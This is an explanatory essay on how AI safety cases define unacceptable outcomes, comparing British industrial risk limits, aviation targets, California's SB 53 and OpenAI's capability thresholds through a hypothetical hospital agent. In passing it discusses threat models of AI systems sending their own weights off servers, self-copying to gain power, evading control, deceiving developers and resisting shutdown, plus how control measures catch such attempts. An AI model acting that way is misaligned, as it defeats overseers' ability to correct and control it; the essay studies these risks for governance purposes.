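# Defining unacceptable outcomes in AI deployment safety cases

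## What a safety case is and why it must name the outcomes it rules out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to build, license or deploy something dangerous, and a regulator or other reviewer then looks for flaws in it. The usual definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Issue 8 of Defence Standard 00-056, which requires contractors to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in a stated application and environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the same definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

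Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. In 1957 a plutonium production pile at Windscale caught fire, and the first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate followed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the nuclear industry, where inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still assess them. Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash alongside Windscale, and notes that these industries already had safety standards, though often in the form of prescriptive codes. A company could obey every rule in such a code without asking what might go wrong at its own plant.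 By 1998, military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power all required explicit safety cases, according to Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the system is safe enough. An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence (test results, failure data, the findings of outside experts) supports the smallest claims. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that the system counts as unsafe by default until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, point to a published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence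 is enough.

The UK Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", and Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". Neither phrase specifies what is unacceptable, and until someone writes that down, the safety case's top claim cannot fail. The Defence Standard requires contractors to do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence, meaning evidence with the potential to refute a safety claim. Sources of counter-evidence include incidents and accidents. But an incident cannot refute the claim if the developer can decide afterwards that the case did not cover incidents of that kind.

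Developers also need to name unacceptable outcomes early, while they can still change the design. The UK Ministry of Defence ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least preferred: eliminate it, substitute something less dangerous, add engineering controls, add administrative controls, use protective equipment, and monitor. The options at the top are mostly design choices. A developer who first lists the unacceptable outcomes when the model is finished has largely lost those options and must rely on guardrails. This is the main criticism Feakins and colleagues make of AI safety cases so far. They draw a comparison with aerospace, where the argument that a system is safe to deploy rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of that argument.

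Hazard, risk and loss mean different things, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hospital group runs an AI agent that answers patients' messages, books appointments and edits the group's software, at one million tasks a month. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the agent's ability to change the code that prints dosage labels. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, in this case how often such a change would go wrong and how badly it would harm patients. A loss is any adverse outcome, physical or not, that people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as a poisoned patient, a leaked medical record or a week of cancelled clinics. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a narrower definition, which includes physical and psychological harm to people but excludes damage to assets or the environment where no one comes to harm. Under that definition, a leaked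 record might not count unless the leak made somebody ill, but a hospital would want to count it either way.

### From "no catastrophe" to a list of outcomes

Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Its six-step method is modelled on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers examine each part of a system and ask how it could fail and what would happen if it did.

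1. **Define the system and the decision.** The developer describes everything it wants to deploy (AI models, ordinary software and the people who work with them) and where it would operate. An example is giving 1,000 test users access through a chat console.
2. **Specify unacceptable outcomes.** The developer breaks the claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes.
3. **Justify the deployment assumptions.** Some claims do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as the claim that outsiders cannot steal the model. Auditors can test these separately, for example by trying to break in.
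4. **Divide the system into subsystems.** A deployment can run to millions of model instances, so the developer analyses small units: one agent, say, and the classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. **Assess each subsystem by itself.** The developer looks for ways in which a subsystem could bring about an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others, and argues that the probability is acceptably low.
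6. **Assess the subsystems together.** The developer does the same for outcomes that arise from their interaction.

Step two gets only a few sentences and two diagrams, although every later step depends on it. Nobody can test the claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe, so Clymer and colleagues replace it with claims such as "AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction", or that all model weights will remain on the company's servers. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.) They then split the claim about weights. One part is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful assistance from AI systems. That depends on the company's security and the thieves' skill, so it belongs to step three. Another is that the AI systems will not themselves send the weights off the servers, which the developer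 addresses in steps four to six because it concerns the systems' own behaviour.

Once an outcome is this concrete, a developer can work backwards from it to a test. One of the outcomes in the paper is that an AI system acquires destructive power on its own. One strategy would be to earn money and copy itself across the internet until it had significant resources. Testing that directly would be reckless, so the developer picks a harmless proxy task, such as setting up an account on an online labour marketplace without help. If the system cannot do that, it presumably cannot do the rest. The example dates from 2024, and Clymer and colleagues expected arguments from inability to fail as models improved. Developers can still work from outcome to strategy to test using a different task.

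The decomposition cannot guarantee that nothing has been left out. A catastrophe might arrive by a route that nobody listed, and every later step of the argument would still appear sound. Clymer and colleagues offer their own table of outcomes only as an illustration, and they accept that red teams, who attack a system before others do, will inevitably miss some threats. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers may not notice. They propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" against the AI system. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were in any event meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a stronger objection to the format than to the concern behind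 it, so someone other than the developer still has to check what the list is missing.

The list also fixes the meaning of the probabilities in step five. A naive calculation would give each of *n* subsystems an independent probability *p* of bringing about an unacceptable outcome, so that the chance of at least one doing so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this, partly because developers would notice failed attempts and react. Take a company that withdraws all its AI systems the first time it catches a competent attempt at catastrophe. The question is then whether an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent, that probability is

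*s* / (*s* + *c*),

where *s* is the chance that a given attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the company catches it. With illustrative values of 2% for *s* and 18% for *c* (the other 80% of attempts fail unnoticed), the answer is 10%. To keep this part of the risk below 0.1%, the developer would have to show that the chance of any competent attempt happening at all is under 1%. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls, and the paper's suggested correction is to allow the system a conservative number of practice runs before anyone measures *s*.

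In this formula, "succeeds" means "reaches an outcome on the list". If the developer removes "weights leave the servers" from the list, *s* can fall, which lowers the estimated risk even though the system has not changed. A reviewer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell that the list was shortened.

### Three definitions in one account

Clymer and colleagues describe failure in several ways. They formally define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The safety case must show that the probability of the AI systems causing one is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%, a figure they don't defend. The claim about weights instead describes a state of affairs, with no damage figure, that can occur before anyone is harmed. Finally, the whole argument holds only for a specified deployment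 setting and period, called the deployment window. A company that wants to extend the window needs a new assessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates.

Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. If a thief copies the weights in the second month and never uses them, the claim about weights has failed, but nobody has suffered the damage that the severity figure measures. If the company opens the system to a new group of users without reassessing it and no harm follows, the weights are still secure, but the company is now doing something that its argument does not cover. An AI system could also help to cause thousands of deaths while its weights stay on the right servers and every user is one the company had planned for.

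The states beneath the claim about catastrophe are formally only a means to establish it, but because the developer tests those states, they become the working definition of failure in practice. Feakins and colleagues raise the same issue with the example of goal misspecification, in which designers give a system a goal that differs from what they meant. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars or already when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides.

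Definitions of an unacceptable outcome can be sorted into three kinds. Under a limit-based definition, an outcome is unacceptable when a measured or estimated quantity passes a stated number. Under a prohibited-state definition, named events or conditions are unacceptable regardless of the damage that follows. Under a scope-limited definition, the developer claims safety only for the conditions it has analysed, and operating outside them is itself a failure. Clymer and colleagues ask for a reassessment in that situation but do not call it a failure. These labels describe existing practice but are not an official taxonomy, and neither Clymer and colleagues nor the UK Ministry of Defence uses them. One safety case can contain all three kinds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that combines a yearly probability of a mass-fatality event with a set of capability red lines, and requires the developer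 to write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

For the hospital agent, the first step is fairly easy. The system consists of the agent, the booking, messaging and other software it can reach, and the staff who oversee it. The setting is one hospital group, and the volume is one million tasks a month, or twelve million a year. The second step is harder. A threshold of thousands of deaths is useless here, because an agent that books appointments could fail badly for years without coming near it. Clymer and colleagues limit their own definition to catastrophes but accept that others may write safety cases about harms such as bias. The agent's tasks can also go wrong in different ways. A bad answer to a message about chest pain can injure one person within the hour. A booking error delays one treatment, while a slight bias in who gets early appointments might show up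 only in the annual figures. A faulty software edit can affect every patient at once, or it can give the agent access to records it was never meant to see, with no visible consequence for anyone. Before the agent starts work, the hospital has to decide which of these outcomes would mean that it had failed.

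## Limits on risk: how likely is too likely

The hospital could decide that the agent has failed if it adds more than, say, one in a million to any patient's yearly chance of dying. This is a limit-based definition. The limit is usually a probability of a specified harm over a specified period or amount of use.

Every option open to the hospital carries some risk. Receptionists overlook urgent messages too, and patients may wait longer for an answer if the hospital switches the agent off. One reason to set a limit is that the hospital then has to admit it is accepting some risk and write down how much. AI companies are in the same position. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, so if nobody chooses a level openly, the company chooses one implicitly.

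Probabilities also let the hospital compare hazards. It can hold deaths caused by a wrong dosage label and deaths caused by an unread message to the same standard, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this even without a limit. A limit adds a commitment made in advance, which matters because a company that sees the estimate first has a strong incentive to judge it acceptable.

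Finally, outsiders can check a calculation against a published number. Britain's limits originated in Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. HSE quotes him at the start of the document it wrote in response.

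### The British limits

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the nuclear guidelines to other hazards and divided risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. Risks in between are tolerable if whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Tolerating a risk is different from accepting it, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, describes it as being willing to live with the risk for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible.

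ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) turn these regions into nine numerical targets. Each has a basic safety level, which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a basic safety objective, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. The main British figures, all per year, are:

| Outcome | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
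| Death of a given member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| One accident at a major industrial site kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | no figure |
| Death of a given person off a nuclear site, from accidents there (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents at a nuclear site kill 100 or more, at once or eventually (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Three of the rows concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. The other two concern societal risk, the chance that many people die in one event. A regulator needs to limit both, because a chemical works next to a large town could pose a small risk to each resident and still have an intolerable chance of killing hundreds at once.

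These numbers reflect political judgements as much as engineering ones. The criterion for 50 deaths comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It may be even less suitable for software.

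The upper limits for individuals also "rarely bite", as HSE admits. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better.

### A curve for frequency and severity

A criterion for 50 deaths does not set a limit for 10 deaths or 1,000. Engineers handle this with an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency *F* of events that kill *N* or more people against *N*, normally on logarithmic scales. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart, and a site fails if any part of its curve lies above that line.

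HSE published only a single point. To extend it, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumed a line through that point with a slope of −1. On such a line *F* multiplied by *N* stays constant, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer:

*F*(*N*) = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*) = 0.01/*N* per year.

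The limit for 100 deaths or more is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year. The guidance put the broadly acceptable boundary 100 times lower, which would be 1 in a million a year.

ONR's limit for 100 deaths is ten times stricter than this calculated point, and ONR also counts people who die of radiation-induced illness over the following century, so the two British regulators differ by at least a factor of ten. Probabilities may be comparable across hazards, but regulators' limits vary widely. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

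### ALARP

Most of the numbers in the table are not law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires companies to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which HSE and ONR treat as the same test as ALARP. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR states that its targets, apart from legal limits on radiation doses, are policy guidance for inspectors. A plant that exceeds a basic safety level may keep operating for a time if its owner shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, although ONR tells inspectors to consider shutting it down.

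HSE's withdrawn guidance shows how to apply the test with figures. It valued the prevention of one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and multiplied this by a factor for gross disproportion, which was at least 1 and rose with the level of risk, up to a suggested 10. Preventing 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all, would therefore be worth £330,000 before applying the factor. An operator near the bottom of the tolerable region might reject a safeguard with this benefit if it cost much more than £330,000, whereas one near the top could reject it only if it cost more than £3.3 million.

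UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE insists the disproportion must always be "gross" but does not define the word. UKOPA suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. ONR likewise starts from "relevant good practice", the standards it already recognises as satisfying the law, and does not accept an argument based on cost-benefit analysis alone. This approach works in an industry with decades of accepted practice, but the developer of a new kind of AI agent has few comparable cases to consult. It would have to rely more on its own contestable judgement of whether the disproportion is gross.

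### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known limit. In the United States, the probability of a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the figure to the 1970s, when there were about four aircraft accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems accounted for 10% of them, that was four accidents per 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion.

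The 100 is an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each could meet its own limit while the aircraft as a whole missed the objective by a factor of ten. Engineers have long experience of which aircraft systems can cause a crash. For an AI agent, the count would be a guess, and any outcomes missing from the safety case's list would also be missing from the count.

Aviation regulators do not rely on probability alone, either. In its guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 1988) told designers to assume that any single component could fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that no such failure would prevent a safe landing. A manufacturer could not defend a design that depended on one part by arguing that the part almost never breaks. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced that guidance but kept this requirement.

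The same circular contains an exception that matters for AI, in which the FAA drops its numerical limit because it cannot define the scenarios needed to calculate a probability. The agency exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the general requirement, since too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine how likely one is. Instead, it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

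### A risk threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose that AI companies and regulators adopt limits they call risk thresholds, which specify both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a threshold might require that an AI system raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. They contrast this with a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards and is used in place of a direct estimate of risk.

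They also argue that a risk threshold measures what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold can target an ability that turns out to be harmless. A risk threshold specifies how safe a company should be without prescribing how to get there, so a regulator need not lock in today's safeguards while the technology is changing. It also creates a reason to act on risk estimates that a company might otherwise produce and ignore.

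However, the paper accepts that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and they can exploit the uncertainty to get the figure they want, with what the paper calls "an added veneer of plausibility". The paper suggests using outside assessors and breaking a scenario into stages, with different people estimating each stage. These measures would make deliberate manipulation harder, but they cannot supply missing data.

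A further complaint is that general-purpose AI has too many uses for its developer to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law face the same difficulty and deal with it by restricting which consequences count. Someone then has to draw up the restrictions, and several of them can change the result:

- **Number of scenarios.** US regulators once limited the risk from debris, toxic release and blast at rocket launches separately, at 30 in a million each. They later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three. Had they applied the old figure to the total, they would have made the rule three times stricter.
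- **Period.** A twelve-month window suits company planning, but a biological weapon might take several years to develop and would fall outside it.
- **Baseline.** For an existing danger such as cybercrime, the authors would usually limit the increase that the AI system causes. But if each company measures the increase against what its competitors' systems already make possible, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

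The authors also do not specify what the limit should be. Setting it means deciding how to weigh benefits against deaths, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They see no neutral way to make these decisions, and regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make them.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, because the risk estimates are weak. A company or regulator first sets a tolerable level of risk. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions depend on tests of capability, which are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Even then, the risk threshold should inform the choice but not determine it. They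 would also let companies consult risk estimates directly before a release, for instance under a rule that companies notify the board or the regulator when an estimate exceeds the limit.

This is a sensible compromise, though it only moves the unreliable estimate to an earlier stage. If the risk model is wrong, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and accurate testing will not reveal the mistake. The compromise mostly improves incentives. A company has less at stake when it estimates the risk of a hypothetical ability a year before any product has it than when it produces the estimate in the week of a launch. Koessler and colleagues think the pressure would be weaker in the indirect case but still noticeable.

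When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies were moving towards capability thresholds. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which could be based on risk estimates, model capabilities or other factors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on capabilities, but none appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In its 2018 principles, Google promised to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold. The US standards agency NIST recommended that companies define "risk tolerances" but gave little guidance on how. A year later, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, still described company frameworks as built around "tripwire capabilities". She proposed that a hypothetical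 US government project halt development at defined risk thresholds, with a separate team estimating the probability of catastrophe.

### A licence to stop, and the trouble with averages

A company that has met a limit may see no reason to reduce the risk further, even if the limit is 1 in 10,000 and its estimate is 1 in 11,000. Worse, a company that just misses the limit may find it cheaper to revise its estimate than to reduce the risk. ONR warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to meet a target, since a small change in a number "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

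British regulators answer this objection with ALARP. The duty to reduce risk continues below the upper limit and, in law, below the lower one too. ONR describes its basic safety objective as a way of directing inspectors' time and says it is "not a green light" for operators to forget ALARP. In practice, the duty has less force at the bottom of the scale. Inspectors generally don't press for improvements there, and HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed that a company following good practice in that region needed only to consider further measures that were obvious and cheap. That seems tolerable when the risk estimate is sound. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, as it could be for a new AI system, inspectors will have turned to other matters while the risk is still high. A regulator who adopted the number for AI without the ALARP duty would have no answer to the objection.

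An average can also hide a greater risk to a few people. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1.51 million, inside the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. Despite the low average, HSE took enforcement action and publicised the need for annual checks.

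Regulators have since built protections against this into the calculation. UKOPA tells pipeline operators to assess individual risk for the hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people off site. For some of its targets, ONR imagines a person who lives near the plant and stays directly downwind for as long as the release lasts. HSE's withdrawn guidance required that no group be left with relatively high individual risks that were not ALARP, and let inspectors demand more spending on safety where a hospital, children or elderly people were nearby. ONR also cautions that averaging risk over a year can be inappropriate when a plant runs at higher risk for a short period, for example during maintenance.

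These protections answer the objection when the analyst knows who is most exposed. An analyst can identify the person downwind from a map and a wind chart. But for an AI agent, the exposed group might be patients who describe symptoms in a second language, and the hospital may discover this only after some of them have been harmed.

### A clause for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital group has 400,000 patients. If it copied HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, it could accept 40 deaths a year from an agent that answers messages and books appointments. No hospital would sign that. The British figure is a backstop for hazardous industries, and the hospital needs a much lower one. It might write:

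> The agent is not safe enough to operate if an independent estimate puts its risk above either of two limits: 0.1 deaths or permanent injuries a year among all patients, or a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of death or permanent injury for any patient in the most exposed group. The estimate must be made before deployment and repeated every year. No single failure, however unlikely, may be able to cause death or permanent injury. Even below both limits, the hospital will adopt any further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

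The numbers are illustrative. The first limit allows one serious harm every ten years, an average risk of 1 in 4 million per patient. At twelve million tasks a year, that is one serious harm per 120 million tasks, and it is doubtful that anyone could show a system meets this limit.

The second limit caps the risk to each person, because a low average can still leave a small group at higher risk. Suppose 2,000 patients take a drug for which a wrong dosage label could be fatal. Under the first limit alone, the whole allowance of 0.1 harms could fall on them, a risk of 1 in 20,000 each. The second limit lowers that to 1 in 100,000. Under the rule on single failures, borrowed from aviation, a faulty edit to the label software must not be able to reach a patient unless an independent check, such as a pharmacist's, also fails.

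The hospital's risk estimate should not subtract the deaths that the agent prevents by answering faster. Otherwise, an agent that saved ten patients and killed ten others would appear to carry no risk. Those benefits may justify a higher limit, and the hospital can argue for one openly. The clause covers only death and permanent injury, so leaked records and cancelled clinics would need separate clauses.

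## Severity and capability thresholds: how bad is bad enough to count

The hospital's clause limits how likely a harm may be. AI laws and company policies usually set a severity threshold instead, which is the amount of harm, such as a number of deaths or a dollar value of damage, at which an outcome counts as catastrophic. They usually don't say how likely that outcome may be, so developers use what a model can do as a substitute. If tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards without first estimating how many amateurs would try.

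### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, which leaves out damage that builds up gradually. The model must also have done one of three things:

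- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that anyone could already find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property, so market value lost after a disappointing product launch cannot make the launch a catastrophe under the law.

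The list of causes in California's definition matters as much as the numbers. Suppose an AI agent misreads a table, prints the wrong dose on labels across a chain of hospitals and kills 60 patients. The death toll exceeds 50, but the risk of such an accident would probably fall outside the definition. The agent built no weapon, attacked no computer and never evaded anyone's control, and a person who made the same honest mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault.

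The law also does not forbid developers from taking catastrophic risks. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, but the developer chooses them, and the law sets no probability of catastrophe above which the developer must keep a model off the market.

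California sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about any "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures one person. The term also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations under a California law and a European Union code of practice, uses figures close to those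 in the California law.

| | California's SB 53 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
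| Single incident | Required | Not required, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Required for these figures |
| Causes covered | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | "Meaningful" increase in risk | "Foreseeable and material" |
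| Exclusions | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; lost share value | Harm already possible with older tools; harm that no available test can track | None in the definition |

Thresholds that use the same number can count different harms. An attack that killed 30 people and maimed 300 would exceed California's threshold, which includes injuries, but not the figure of 50 fatalities in OpenAI's governance document. OpenAI gives that figure as one example of what its definition includes, so the company could still decide to count the attack.

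### Dollars per death

Each definition pairs a number of people with a sum of money, and dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied price per death. A California State Assembly committee summarised an earlier version of the state's bill as having a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. The table also includes Clymer and colleagues' definition of catastrophe. The calculation uses 2,000 for "thousands" and 2 billion for "billions", since neither word gives an exact figure.

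| Definition | People | Dollars | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | 2,000 | 2 billion | 1 million |
| SB 53, earlier version | 100 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | 50 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 | 200 billion | 100 million |

OpenAI's ratio is the least certain. It would be $22 million with 9,000 deaths and $200 billion in damage, but $450 million with 2,000 deaths and $900 billion. California's law and OpenAI's policy also count serious or grave injuries, so their ratios are not strictly "per death".

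None of these ratios shows what a legislature or a company thinks a life is worth. California's legislators doubled the implied price of a life when they lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the dollar amount alone, but that doesn't mean they had come to value a life twice as highly. The thresholds for people and dollars in each definition are also alternatives, so harms that fall short of both can't be combined to meet one. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $950 million of property would reach neither of California's thresholds, since the law requires *more* than 50. An incident that destroyed $1.1 billion of data and hurt no one would reach one of them. The £1.65 million per death in HSE's withdrawn guidance differs from these ratios because a company could use it to decide how much to spend on a safeguard.

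The ratios between thresholds show which kinds of harm a definition is likely to miss. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about 40 times the one in California's law for deaths and about 200 times for dollars, so purely economic harm has to be enormous before OpenAI's definition includes it. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion in property losses and injured nobody would reach fifty times California's threshold but only a quarter of OpenAI's.

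### Five conditions for tracking a risk

Severity alone does not put a risk on OpenAI's list. The company gives a capability its full attention, with tests before each major release and safeguards prepared in advance, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
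3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the thresholds for deaths or dollars.
4. **Net new.** People could not already cause it, on that scale or at that cost, with tools available without frontier AI, for example in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

The requirement that a harm be net new deals with a problem that Koessler and colleagues raised, in which each company measures its own contribution against whatever its competitors have released. At least when deciding what to track, OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which does not change when a competitor releases a reckless product.

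Measurability is harder to defend as a condition. It makes sense for a policy that depends on tests, but a risk can be severe before anyone knows how to test for it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI placed a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a lower class called research categories, where the company studies a risk but has not set the same thresholds. OpenAI also dropped persuasion because it did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that decision unconvincing. A safety case that covers only the tracked risks would therefore omit some dangers because the tests are immature, even though those dangers may be severe.

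### From a threat to a test

OpenAI's framework defines two capability thresholds for each tracked risk. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical when it could create a new kind of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, a High model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards needed.

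Other developers have similar schemes, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare both with the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Engineers choose an integrity level from a risk assessment and calculate the factor by which the equipment must reduce the risk. AI developers instead choose safeguards based on what a model can do, usually without calculating such a factor. Critics have challenged the engineering levels for decades, but those levels tend to be based on shared industry standards, which frontier AI still lacks.

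OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, shows how the process works. The company begins with a threat model, a description of how a capability might lead to harm. In cybersecurity, a model that could break into any software might let one person attack military or industrial systems, with catastrophic results. The company then defines the threshold by what the model can do. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general instruction.

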